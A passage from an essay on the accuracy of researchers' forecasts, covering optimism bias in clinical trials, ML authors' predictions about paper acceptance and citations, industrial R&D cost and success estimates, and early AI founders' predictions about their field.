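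With 45 successes in 104 trials, the long-run success rate for trials like these could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 53%. The mean forecast of 59.6% is above that range, so the investigators were probably too optimistic, by somewhere between about 7 and 26 percentage points. The 95% interval for their Brier score is 0.20 to 0.30, so their forecasts may have been slightly better or slightly worse than giving every trial a 50% chance, which would score 0.25. For the timing forecasts, which covered 536 trials, the interval is 0.50 to 0.55, so these were clearly worse than 50% guesses.

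It is harder to know whether the investigators said what they believed. Some may have wanted to sound confident. Nearly all answered in multiples of five, which may mean they gave the question little thought. The most common forecast for the primary result was 50%. Under research ethics, a trial should begin only when there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better, so some investigators may have thought 50% was the proper answer.

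### Effects that trial designers assumed

Trial protocols contain another kind of forecast, which researchers make without being surveyed. Small effects take more patients to detect than large ones, so trial designers must assume an effect size before deciding how many patients to recruit. Anyone can later compare that assumption with the result.

Cancer trials usually report a treatment's effect as a *hazard ratio*, the rate of deaths or relapses under the new treatment divided by the rate under the old one. A hazard ratio of 0.70 means the rate was 30% lower under the new treatment. Dividing the observed hazard ratio by the one researchers assumed when planning the trial gives 1 if the treatment worked as well as they assumed, and more than 1 if it did worse.

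*Optimism bias leads to inconclusive results* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2011) compared the treatment effects researchers expected with those they observed in 359 phase 3 trials by research groups working under the US National Cancer Institute. The median ratio between the expected and observed hazard or odds ratios was 1.34 in conclusive trials and 1.86 in inconclusive ones. The treatment effect matched the researchers' expectations in only 17% of the trials.

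In *Optimism Bias in Contemporary National Clinical Trial Network Phase 3 Trials*, Zakeri, Noticewala and colleagues examined whether optimism bias had decreased in the National Cancer Institute's trials from 2007 to 2017. The full version, *‘Optimism bias’ in contemporary national clinical trial network phase III trials*, covers 130 trials. The median ratio of the observed hazard ratio to the assumed one was 1.07 in trials that found a significant effect and 1.32 in the rest. At 1.32, a trial whose designers had assumed a 30% reduction in hazard would have observed a reduction of about 8%.

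These medians are lower than the older ones, but the two sets are not quite comparable. Djulbegovic and colleagues sorted trials by whether the answer was conclusive, and a trial can conclusively find no benefit. The later study sorted them by statistical significance, which makes the significant trials look well forecast because a large observed effect makes a result significant. By another measure, forecasts were worse in the later trials, since the treatment did at least as well as the protocol projected in only 9.8% of them.

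The clearest sign of optimism in the later study is how few trials succeeded. With 80% power and correct assumptions, about 104 of the 130 trials should have found a significant benefit, but only 28 did. Nearly two thirds of the protocols contained no justification for the assumed effect size.

Jansen, Groenwold and Dekkers (2025), in *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism*, looked beyond cancer at 50 trials that a Dutch ethics committee approved between 2015 and 2018. To compare effects across trials, they divided each one by the spread of the outcome among patients. The median assumed effect was 0.60 and the median observed effect was 0.43, and the assumed effect was too large in 40 of the 50 trials. The committee asked for a justification of the assumed effect in only three cases. Overestimates were small or absent among trials with industry sponsors, trials that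 relied on pilot data and, in contrast to the American record, cancer trials, although only seven of the 50 were cancer trials.

### Belief or budget

An assumed effect may reflect what a team can afford and not what it believes. The number of patients a trial needs grows with the inverse square of the effect. For two equal groups, 80% power and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number per group is roughly

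$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

where *d* is the effect on the scale that Jansen and colleagues used. An effect of 0.60 requires 44 patients per group, and an effect of 0.43 requires 85. A team that expects 0.43 but can recruit only 88 patients in all has a reason to write 0.60 in the protocol, because the trial then looks big enough on paper. Its real chance of a significant result would be about 52%.

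Benjamin and colleagues argue against reading protocols as evidence of optimism. *Accuracy of Event Rate and Effect Size Estimation in Major Cardiovascular Trials* lists money, feasibility and laboratory studies that exaggerate effects among the possible reasons for inflated assumptions in heart research, but could not establish which applied. The small overestimates in industry trials are consistent with a shortage of money inflating assumptions elsewhere, because companies can usually pay for more patients, but also with companies having better early data. There were only 15 industry trials.

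The survey of investigators helps separate sincere optimism from budget pressure, because a high probability in a survey doesn't make a trial cheaper. A team that had knowingly inflated its assumed effect would know that its trial was too small, and should have forecast about 52% or less. The investigators' mean forecast was 59.6%, and 43.3% of the trials succeeded. Budgets may well explain much of the gap in the protocols, but some of the optimism seems sincere.

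### Forecasts by authors of machine learning papers

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received 9,034 papers in 2021 and accepted 25.8% of them. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey that began four days after the deadline and asked authors for the probability that each of their papers would be accepted. The 9,907 forecasts had a median of 70% and a mean of 67.7%.

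The authors knew the base rate when they made their forecasts, because the question included the conference's acceptance rate over the previous four years, about 21%. Many presumably thought that their own paper was well above average. Some were right, but the group as a whole was not, since 27% of the forecasts were for papers that the conference later accepted, almost the same share as among all submissions.

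Authors' forecasts of up to 35% matched the actual acceptance rates quite well. Above 35%, where most of the forecasts lay, the forecast was unrelated to whether the paper was accepted, so a paper whose author said 90% was no more likely to get in than one whose author said 50%. In more than 5% of the forecasts, the author gave a 100% chance of acceptance.

The authors had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Rastogi and colleagues had told them that reviewers and co-authors would never see their answers, but concede that some authors may have feared a leak. As in the trials, people were optimistic even though they had no grant or contract to win.

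Experience improved forecasts only a little, if at all. Rastogi and colleagues used an author's role in the review process as a rough measure of seniority. The most senior authors, whom the conference had invited to oversee other reviewers, had a Brier score of 0.33. Authors invited as ordinary reviewers scored 0.36, a difference that could be due to chance, and authors with neither invitation did worse. Women's forecasts were slightly less accurate than men's, at 0.44 against 0.40. All these groups did worse than someone who forecast 25% for every paper, who would have scored about 0.19.

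Even the small advantage of senior authors may reflect a higher acceptance rate rather than better judgement. If everyone forecast a 70% chance of acceptance, a group with 25% of its papers accepted would score 0.39 and a group with 35% accepted would score 0.35, where lower is better.

### Authors' rankings of their own papers

Rastogi and colleagues also asked authors with several submissions to rank them by scientific contribution. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected paper higher 34% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Ranking the same papers by the authors' forecasts of acceptance gave a similar result.

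This seems to conflict with the finding that forecasts above 35% carried no information. The likely explanation is that authors use the scale differently. One author's 60% and 80% may correspond to another's 80% and 95%, so comparing numbers across authors reveals little even if each author has the order partly right. A funder with the same problem would learn more by asking one applicant to rank five projects than by comparing the probabilities that five applicants gave for one project each.

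When two people had written the same two papers together and each ranked one above the other, they disagreed about which was better 32% of the time, about as often as authors disagreed with the conference. They disagreed even though both knew the work from the inside. They may have valued different things, such as a clean theorem or a useful program, or each may have preferred the paper they had done more work on.

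After the first reviews arrived, authors reported that their view of their paper had become more positive in more than 30% of the responses about papers that the conference later rejected. Only 12% of possible responses came in at this stage, so the figure is rough.

### Why acceptance is a weak measure of promise

Acceptance depends heavily on luck. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS sent 10% of the submissions to two independent committees, which made different decisions on 23% of them. If a committee has a probability *p* of accepting a given paper, two committees will disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and a forecaster who knows *p* exactly will have an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*). The best possible average score is therefore half the disagreement rate, or about 0.115. Luck can explain why authors struggled to tell which papers would get in, but not why they expected more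 than twice as many acceptances as there were, because luck helps as many papers as it harms when places are limited.

*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) simulates decisions at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, where reviewers for the 2027 edition can choose from only four ratings. Even if the reviewers made no mistakes, so many papers would tie that the conference would select only 77.5% of those that belong in the top 32%.

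The NeurIPS survey is good evidence that researchers overrate their standing among competitors, but only indirect evidence about whether they can tell if an idea will work. Even a perfectly reliable committee judges finished work, whereas an agenda-holder has to predict results that do not exist yet. The committee also has a limited number of places, so a good paper can lose its place to a better one, while the success of one agenda need not prevent the success of another.

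### Newer surveys and later impact

A survey at ICML, a third large machine learning conference, found a much smaller error. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, collected rankings from 1,342 authors who had submitted more than one paper. They also asked each author how likely reviewers were to rate the author's lowest-ranked paper at least as highly as the top-ranked one. The average answer was 36.6%, and it happened to 42.2% of the authors. They were overconfident by about 6 percentage points, compared with roughly 42 at NeurIPS. They seem to have known that reviewers were unreliable when they compared two of their own papers, a question that an author can't answer just by having a high opinion of all their work.

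In a follow-up, *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) counted the citations that 1,527 of the ICML submissions received over 16 months. Citations are a closer measure of promise than acceptance is. The papers that authors had ranked first averaged 20 citations, twice as many as those they had ranked last. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 (77%) were first on at least one author's list. By comparison, the 797 authors could have ranked at most 52% of all the papers first, leaving ties aside.

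The doubling comes mostly from a few highly cited papers. Among accepted papers, the median was 8 citations for those ranked first and 6 for those ranked last. Among rejected papers, the medians were 3 and 2. Authors could sometimes spot an exceptional paper, but for a typical pair their preference was a weak predictor of citations.

Su and colleagues conclude that authors predicted citations better than reviewers did. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, Su and Su explain how the conference has since used authors' rankings to flag doubtful reviews. For accepted papers, the comparison depends on the most-cited paper, which had 979 citations. Its authors ranked it first, but its review score was lower than those of their other submissions. If that paper counts once in each average, leaving it out narrows the gap between the papers authors ranked highest and lowest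 from about 14 citations to 10, but widens the gap between those with the highest and lowest final review scores from about 8 to 11. The authors' advantage is more convincing among rejected papers. Those that authors ranked highest averaged 12.4 citations and those they ranked lowest averaged 6.4, while the papers that reviewers scored highest and lowest averaged 10.0 and 9.2.

Authors can also influence citations, for instance by giving talks about their favorite paper or building on it. Su and colleagues found the same pattern after removing self-citations, so self-citation alone does not explain it. They have repeated the survey at ICML in 2024 and 2025 and at NeurIPS in 2025, and expect the results to extend these findings.

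Predictions about experiments can be checked without relying on reviewers or citations. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), a paper on automatic methods for improving the instructions given to language models, the authors published 18 predictions about five follow-up studies before collecting the data, each with a criterion for judging whether it held. Five held, nine failed and four held in part, even though the authors had already worked extensively with the same measurements. They attached no probabilities, so their degree of overconfidence can't be measured. At least one of the failed predictions was too pessimistic, as the authors had expected the best improvement to stay below a set ceiling.

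## Company records of forecast and actual project success

Many firms record what they expect from a research project before they approve it, and their accounts later show what it cost. These forecasts helped decide which projects got money, unlike those of the trial investigators and conference authors. Researchers who examined such records in the 1960s found that the forecasts predicted the outcomes of individual projects poorly, but work at Monsanto and Sandoz gave more favourable results.

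### Cost estimates in five laboratories

Meadows and Marquis (1968), in *Characteristics and Implications of Forecasting Errors in the Selection of R&D Projects*, compared forecasts with results for 144 completed projects in five commercial laboratories. Three of the laboratories belonged to chemical companies, one to an instrument maker that worked for NASA and the Department of Defense, and one to an equipment manufacturer. Mansfield and Brandenburg (1966) had already published a case study of the equipment manufacturer's laboratory, *The Allocation, Characteristics, and Outcome of the Firm's Research and Development Portfolio*.

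The forecasts came from the forms that staff completed when managers first approved a project. Accounting records supplied the actual costs, and each project's leader reported whether it had succeeded technically and commercially. A project succeeded technically if it produced the intended product, and commercially if that product also sold. Leaders may have judged technical success generously, but they had less room to do so with commercial success because it depended on sales.

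Meadows and Marquis first tested the cost estimates for technically successful projects in laboratories A and B. They fitted a straight line to predict actual cost from estimated cost, which corrected for consistent bias. Even after this correction, laboratory A's estimates, the better of the two sets, explained only 25% of the variance in actual costs. Predicting costs from these estimates would therefore have given a typical error only about 13% smaller than predicting the average cost for every project (√0.75 ≈ 0.87). By comparison, the psychology students' best estimates of when they would submit their theses explained about 59% of the variance in the time they took.

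Laboratory C forecast only one year's spending at a time, and its estimates explained between 57% and 74% of the variance. One year's spending is easier to forecast than a whole project's. A team may also treat an annual estimate as a budget and spend to match it, which would make the estimate look more accurate than it was.

In laboratory B, 38% of the projects cost no more than their estimates, but a quarter cost more than 2.4 times their estimates. Meadows and Marquis suggested that managers apply such a record to new projects. If staff estimated that a project would cost $10,000, the laboratory's director could assume a 25% chance that it would cost more than $24,000 and a 25% chance that it would cost less than $8,000. This is an early version of reference class forecasting, with the firm's past projects as the reference class. It gives the director a realistic range of costs but doesn't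 help identify which projects will overrun.

### Probabilities of success

Staff at laboratory A and at the equipment manufacturer also estimated each project's probabilities of technical and commercial success. Laboratory A's commercial forecasts assumed that the project would first succeed technically. Only 23 projects did, and three of them lacked data, so the commercial forecasts could be tested on just 20 projects.

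Meadows and Marquis grouped the projects by stated probability and calculated the share of each group that had succeeded. To test calibration, they drew a band around each share that had a 50% chance of containing the group's true success rate. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, about half the bands would have included the rate that staff predicted. Their main conclusion was that neither the technical nor the commercial probabilities discriminated usefully between more and less successful projects. The commercial forecasts seemed the less reliable of the two.

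Mansfield and Brandenburg interpreted and analysed the equipment manufacturer's probabilities differently. They found a direct relationship between the forecasts and the outcomes but, as Meadows and Marquis quote them, thought it "too weak to permit very accurate predictions".

Twenty projects are too few to rule out moderate forecasting skill. If ten had succeeded and ten had failed, forecasters who ranked projects as well as the investigators surveyed by Benjamin and colleagues would have produced a statistically significant result only about half the time.

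The firms had also already turned down the proposals they thought worst. Suppose that forecasts explain 36% of the variance in merit among all proposals, that forecasts and merit both follow bell curves, and that a firm funds the quarter of proposals with the highest forecasts. Among the funded projects, the forecasts would explain only about 12% of the variance in merit. Laboratory staff may therefore have been fairly good at recognising bad proposals, even though their forecasts were of little use for ranking the projects that managers approved.

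### Money spent on failures

In the three laboratories with the necessary data, unsuccessful projects cost more on average than commercially successful ones and, as a group, overran their estimates by more. A firm that stopped failing projects promptly would often spend less on them than planned, so these firms seem to have persisted for some time. Meadows and Marquis describe a pattern they thought most research managers had seen, in which expected and actual costs kept overtaking each other while the solution always seemed close. Managers who hated to give up would produce this pattern, but so would difficult problems, which cost more and fail more often even under sensible managers.

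More than half of the development money went to projects that did not succeed commercially. Meadows and Marquis blamed forecasting errors and calculated that a firm that predicted success perfectly could cut development spending by half or more without losing any new products.

Only a firm with near-perfect foresight could avoid spending money on failures. If every funded project had a 40% chance of success and was forecast to have one, the forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, but about 60% of the money would still go to failures. Failures can also be worth paying for. *Productivity of Defense RDT&E* (Trozzo, 1971) compares a research strategy that allows for no failures to a factory that loses money by trying to eliminate all scrap. The share of money spent on failures therefore depends on how uncertain the work was as well as how badly people judged it.

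A forecast can also change the result it predicts. Managers use estimates of effort to assign staff. When one project falls behind, they may move people to it from another, which then falls behind or stops. Projects that ended for reasons such as staff shortages or changed market objectives used 27% of the equipment manufacturer's development budget and 10% of the instrument maker's.

Meadows and Marquis describe an unpublished computer simulation by Roberts and Scambos of a project that needed at least 36 months. A 50% error in the initial estimate of effort lengthened it to 58 months, and underestimates caused more delay than overestimates. The result is weak evidence against the idea that optimistic dates help people finish sooner, because the modellers decided how the simulated managers and engineers would react.

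### Larger technical advances

Cost overruns in laboratory B depended on who had proposed the project. On average, projects proposed by the laboratory cost 2.20 times their estimates, those proposed by the marketing department 2.02 times, and those requested by customers 1.27 times. The projects customers requested were also much more likely to succeed commercially. Meadows and Marquis thought customers mostly wanted modifications to existing products, while laboratory staff tended to propose harder technical problems.

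That is plausible, but laboratory staff may also have been more optimistic about their own ideas. The averages cannot separate the two explanations, because the people with the most ambitious proposals also had the most personal stake in them.

Meadows and Marquis supported their interpretation with military evidence from Marshall and Meckling (1962), *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*. Marshall and Meckling worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. For 22 aircraft and missile systems, they divided the latest available estimate of average production cost by the earliest. Two analysts separately adjusted these ratios for inflation and for changes in the number of units, and technical experts classified each system by the size of the advance it attempted.

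| Technical advance | Systems | Mean cost ratio, first analyst | Mean cost ratio, second analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Medium | 6 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Large | 10 | 5.0 | 3.4 |

Meadows and Marquis quote only the second analyst's figures. These cover production costs for 22 systems, but Meadows and Marquis describe them as overruns in 26 development programmes. The error probably makes little difference, since Marshall and Meckling note that development costs followed much the same pattern.

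The ratios vary widely around these averages. The second analyst's ratios for large advances ran from 0.8 to 7.0, and four of those ten systems finished within 20% of the earliest estimate. But three of those four estimates were made fairly late in the programme, when engineers knew much more about what they were building. Multiplying every early estimate by a standard factor would remove the average bias but leave most of this spread. The experts may also have known which systems had overrun, and if that led them to class those systems as more ambitious, the table exaggerates the pattern.

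The ten systems for which Marshall and Meckling had dates entered service two years late on average, after taking 1.5 times as long as predicted. Performance usually fell only slightly short of what the developers had promised, because the armed forces insisted on performance and accepted higher costs and delays instead. Much like Thorne with LIGO, the developers were roughly right that their approach would work but badly underestimated how long it would take and how much it would cost.

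Military contractors had unusual reasons to be optimistic. Under cost-plus contracts, the government covered their costs and paid them a fee, so a firm could win work with a low estimate and lose little when the true cost emerged. Marshall and Meckling warned that privately financed projects might differ. Laboratory B's overruns suggest that private companies were also too optimistic, although its customers' projects came close to the military figure for small advances.

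### Forecasts that move over time

*The validity of subjective probability of success forecasts by R & D project managers* (Souder, 1969) describes an experiment at Monsanto's research laboratories that repeatedly polled employees on the probability that the firm's projects would succeed. For certain types of project, the pattern of change in these forecasts predicted eventual success or failure, and it gave better early warning than several measures that firms commonly used to track progress.

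This is compatible with what Meadows and Marquis found, because they tested the level of the forecast at approval, while Souder tested how it changed afterwards. The changes add information, since people lower their forecasts when experiments go badly. Looking at changes can also cancel out a forecaster's bias. Suppose a manager's forecasts are always 20 percentage points too high. If the right figures are 60% in January and 45% in June, the manager will say 80% and 65%, but the fall of 15 points will be correct.

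A fall in a project's forecast value can reflect a general tendency for such forecasts to fall, rather than bad news about that project. Lint and Pennings (2003), in *The V-shaped value evolution of R&D projects*, point out that a project's expected value should on average stay constant during development, because if it usually fell, forecasters could have lowered it at the start. They found that the average fell after the initial screening, then rose after the first market analysis, but had not returned to its original level by the time firms approved launch funding.

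The first drop is what the optimizer's curse would produce after a screening. The later rise is harder to interpret, because if firms dropped weak projects, the average estimate would rise even if nobody had changed their mind about the rest. A manager who wants to treat changes in a project's estimate as a warning should therefore compare the project with others at the same stage.

Souder's method gives a warning only after work has begun, so it can help a firm stop a bad project sooner but not decide which proposals to start.

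### Long-range forecasts at Sandoz

*Calling the shots in R&D* (Balthasar, Boschi and Menke, 1978), a study of forecasts at the Swiss company Sandoz, makes the boldest claim in favour of researchers' probabilities. According to its subtitle, subjective probability "allows a reliable estimate of potential success five to ten years ahead". That horizon is much longer than most of the industrial projects needed, and closer to the lifespan of a research agenda.

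A company can forecast its total number of successes reliably without knowing which projects will succeed. If a planner knows from past experience that exploratory projects have a 10% chance of success, they can assign that probability to each of 40 new projects and expect four successes. The actual number will usually be between two and six. This forecast would help the company decide how many chemists to hire or how large a pipeline to maintain.

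If Sandoz's forecasts were reliable in this sense, they could be as good as claimed and still have the weakness that Meadows and Marquis found in laboratory A. The drug industry remained interested in such forecasts. *How Bayer Makes Decisions to Develop New Drugs* cites the Sandoz work, and Holzhauer, Hampson and colleagues, most of them at Novartis, have since set out methods for estimating a drug programme's chances of success from experts' judgement.

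### The person giving the probability

Two people at the same firm can give different probabilities of technical success for the same project. Rubenstein and Schröder (1977) studied why in *Managerial Differences in Assessing Probabilities of Technical Success for R&D Projects*. They divided the assessment process into four phases: perception, evaluation, transformation and review. In effect, an assessor takes in information about the project, judges what it means, turns that judgement into a number and reconsiders the number. Personal, organisational and situational differences can affect the estimate.

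Rubenstein and Schröder found that the assessor's relation to the project and rank in the organisation both helped explain why probabilities differed. If old approval forms show 75% for a project assessed by the person who proposed it and 60% for one assessed by a director with no connection to it, the difference may come entirely from who filled in the form. Pooling such figures would make a firm's assessors look worse at ranking projects than they individually were, just as comparing probabilities across conference authors hid some of what each author knew about their own papers.

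The proposer may be optimistic but also know more than the unconnected director, so the difference between their probabilities does not show whose is more accurate. Firms could find out by keeping each person's forecasts and scoring them separately. Ebert (1970), in *Methodology for improving subjective R&D estimates*, suggested that methods from research on subjective probability might improve such estimates and, in some circumstances, help compare assessors' performance. Scoring would be slow, because if projects take five years, a manager who forecasts four a year will have made 20 forecasts before learning how the first batch turned out.

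### Pooling and the mix of projects

Pooling several people's forecasts could explain part of the difference between the favourable and unfavourable studies. Let τ² be the variance in the projects' true merit and *s*² the variance of one judge's errors, and suppose that a share *c* of that error variance is common to all the judges. If *k* judges each estimate a project's merit, the share of the variance in merit that their average explains is

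$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+c\,s^2+(1-c)\,s^2/k}$$

If the variance of forecast errors is four times the variance of the projects' merits, one judge's forecasts explain 20% of the variance in merit. Averaging the forecasts of five judges raises this to 56% if their errors are independent, which would turn a nearly useless set of forecasts into a good one. But if half the error variance is common to all five, perhaps because they have all read the same flattering report, the average explains only 29%. A project team that agrees on a figure in a meeting may gain even less from having several judges.

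The forecasters' distance from the work is a less convincing explanation of Souder's result, because his forecasts came from project managers. Even if these managers were close to the projects, they may have given useful warnings if they were willing to lower their forecasts when things went wrong.

The accuracy of a laboratory's forecasts can depend as much on its mix of projects as on its forecasters. If a laboratory works on both routine modifications and ambitious inventions, its forecasters can rank the projects fairly well by noticing which ones are harder. The same people would do worse if every project were ambitious. Good forecasts in a mixed portfolio are therefore weak evidence that anyone could rank several equally novel agendas.

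How a firm organises its work may also affect the accuracy of its forecasts. Laboratory C originally grouped its staff by scientific discipline, under a steering committee of senior managers. It then gave most development decisions to teams that combined technical, production and marketing staff. Meadows and Marquis compared the two years before the change with the two years after and found that the same staff's cost forecasts became significantly more accurate. The comparison covered only one laboratory and had no control group, so the reorganisation may not have been the cause, but the improvement suggests that the earlier errors were not simply a fixed trait of the forecasters.

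### Old evidence from few firms

Most of these files are more than fifty years old. Competitors regarded the laboratories that Meadows and Marquis studied as technical leaders, and all the companies were profitable and growing, so incompetence probably does not explain their errors. Thomas (1971) noted in *Some Evidence on the Accuracy of Forecasts for R & D Projects* that the limited earlier evidence suggested cost estimates were "extremely inaccurate", and then added more industrial cases.

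Forecasting has not obviously improved on its own. In *Acquisition Cost Experience and Predictability*, Harman (1971) compared military systems of the 1950s and 1960s and found essentially no net change, although costs grew somewhat less in the later programmes, which had a different structure. In *Fifty years of Research on Accuracy of Capital Expenditure Project Estimates*, Linder reviewed 35 studies published between 1954 and 2002 and concluded that over-optimism seemed to be a problem. Those studies covered capital spending, though, which is often more predictable than research.

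Trozzo objected that studies such as Marshall and Meckling's considered only successful weapon systems. This is slightly unfair, because some of the 22 programmes were cancelled, though all of them had got far enough to have a production cost estimate. The industrial files do include failures, but they have no results for projects that managers refused to fund. They can therefore show that a forecast was too optimistic, but almost never that one was too pessimistic. If a laboratory gave a proposal a 10% chance of success and rejected it, nobody learned whether it would have worked unless another firm took up the idea.

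## Predictions by founders of artificial intelligence programmes

Company records cover projects that lasted a few years. The history of artificial intelligence (AI) comes closer to a test of whole agendas, because the field's founders began making public predictions in the 1950s and computers can now do much of what they described. For each prediction a founder made about their own programme, we can check separately whether anyone reached the goal, whether the founder's approach was what achieved it, and whether it happened on time.

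### Simon's ten-year predictions

The first large agenda was symbolic AI, the attempt to produce intelligence with programs that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote one of the earliest such programs, the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic. In a 1957 talk, Simon said the world already had machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and made four predictions for the next ten years. Simon (1998) explained in an email that he and Newell published the predictions in 1958, which is why some writers put the deadline at 1968.

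| Prediction | Position in 1967 | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | The best program played like a club amateur | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | None had | A program proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996, and AI has since proved far more important results |
| A computer will write music that critics find of considerable aesthetic value | No agreed test | Still no agreed test |
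| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or statements about them | Most did not | Most still do not |

Simon was extrapolating from a short run of successes. In the passage that the blog Conversable Economist (2020) reprints, he noted that one computer played a fair game of checkers and several others knew "the rudiments of chess". His chess forecast assumed that the rules would not bar computers from competing, but exclusion does not explain why it failed. A program called Mac Hack played in human tournaments in 1967 and was nowhere near champion.

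The approach held up only in part. Simon and Newell wanted a chess program to choose as people do, by examining a few promising moves, whereas Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Simon was right about searching ahead through possible moves, which Deep Blue also did. He and his colleagues were wrong about why chess mattered. Muehlhauser (2016), who read many old AI forecasts in context, quotes a history of the field which says early researchers believed great chess playing would reveal "the core of human intellectual behavior", but Deep Blue could only play chess.

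The forecasts about music and psychology were too vague to score strictly. Simon reported that a "competent judge" already found a computer's music aesthetically interesting, so by a lenient standard the music forecast had nearly come true when he made it. Psychologists did borrow ideas from computing during the 1960s, so a generous judge might also give him some credit for the psychology forecast. Critics at the time objected to such vagueness. Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe how the mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without carefully defining those words.

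According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997), Newell increasingly worked on the inflexibility that kept the early programs from becoming a general theory of the mind. He never gave up the agenda, which shows that a founder can know an approach's weaknesses and still expect it to succeed.

### Minsky's generation

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime. He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote more definitely that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" and few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines.

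If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. Computers of that time could beat almost anyone at chess but could not hold a sensible conversation or identify what was in an ordinary photograph. Computers can now do both, and they can also write programs and prove theorems. Minsky was broadly right that the goal could be reached, but his prediction was about thirty years too early. Neural networks, which learn from examples, achieved much of that goal, and Minsky had argued against the version of them that eventually worked.

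A better-known forecast attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In 1970 the reporter Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Muehlhauser found that Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up". Another researcher Darrach had interviewed said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or taken out of context. Darrach also gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald, and claimed that Shakey, a Stanford robot, could explore the moon for months, although it could barely travel along a straight corridor.

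Minsky's memory of what he believed in 1970 is not neutral evidence either. He recalled agreeing with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent machine would take "from four to four hundred years", a range so wide that it is nearly impossible to get wrong. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing this view is from 1981, when it was already clear that the early schedules had failed.

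Muehlhauser also corrects the usual reading of Simon's 1960 claim that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". In context, Simon was discussing which jobs would be worth automating. He expected people to keep an advantage in work that needs flexible handling of rough physical surroundings, in some kinds of problem-solving and in face-to-face services, and that expectation has held up well. Even in context, though, his technical forecast was wrong, because he said that machines would be *technologically* capable of any work by 1980, and they were not.

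### Forecasts that receded

Some early forecasters changed their dates. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he expected an explosion of machine-made science in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. His expected wait grew from 16 years in 1962 to 24 in 1970, although he was not describing exactly the same machine each time.

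McCarthy's estimates became much vaguer. The roboticist Hans Moravec claimed that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. In 1977 McCarthy said it would take five to 500 years, and that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. Widening the range was a sensible response to the evidence, but it gave funders little help with planning.

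Good and McCarthy were probably more optimistic than most AI researchers. Most early publications on AI don't predict how long it would take, and Muehlhauser suspects that doubters had less reason to publish a prediction. When Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists in or near the field in 1972, 27% expected machines to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50.

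### The Fifth Generation and Cyc

By the early 1980s, symbolic AI had succeeded commercially with *expert systems*, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. One, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the firm an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Muehlhauser concludes that the decade's optimism was mostly about narrow products like R1. It would therefore be unfair to count every disappointment of the 1980s as a failed promise of human-level AI.

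Japan's trade ministry announced the Fifth Generation project in 1981 and ran it for ten years from 1982, at a cost of about ¥54 billion, or more than $400 million. Its planners wanted parallel computers that could make between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second. They also wanted software that could converse with people and translate between languages, with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy.

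The engineers reached the lower end of the hardware target, but the project did not deliver the planned conversation and translation software. Meanwhile, ordinary workstations had become so fast that few customers wanted special machines for logic. Good machine translation came in the second half of the 2010s, from neural networks running on chips originally designed for video games. The ministry was right that people would want such software, but it chose the wrong approach and was about 25 years early.

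American companies responded to the Japanese announcement by setting up a research consortium in Texas. There, in 1984, Douglas Lenat began Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense by hand, such as the fact that a person cannot be in two places at once. Lenat thought programs needed a large stock of such knowledge before they could learn much by reading. In 1986 he and his colleagues estimated that the job would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years.

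By the time Lenat died in 2023, Cyc held roughly 30 million statements and had taken around 2,000 person-years and $200 million. This was nearly six times the estimated effort and more than a hundred times the estimated number of rules, although a statement is a smaller unit than a rule. Cyc had paying customers but never began to teach itself as Lenat had hoped. Large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, acquired a great deal of common sense by reading, with almost none of it written in by hand first.

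Cyc illustrates why an overrun alone may not change a founder's mind. Lenat could treat each shortfall as a sign that the program needed more knowledge, and no amount of added knowledge would have clearly proved him wrong. A target such as "Cyc will learn unaided from a textbook by 1995, or we stop" would have made the agenda testable.

Some AI researchers judged expert systems accurately. In 1984 Minsky and Roger Schank told *Fortune* that these systems used programming techniques about twenty years old that cheaper computers had made practical, and that real advances would require new ideas. The same year, senior researchers held a panel to warn colleagues about excessive expectations. They coined the phrase "AI winter" for the collapse in funding they feared, which came a few years later.

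### Perceptrons and a premature verdict

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the *perceptron*, an early neural network that learns to classify patterns by adjusting the strengths of its connections after each mistake. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected it to grow into a machine that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Writers often attribute this expectation to Rosenblatt instead. The same article included a prediction that later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and instantly translate speech.

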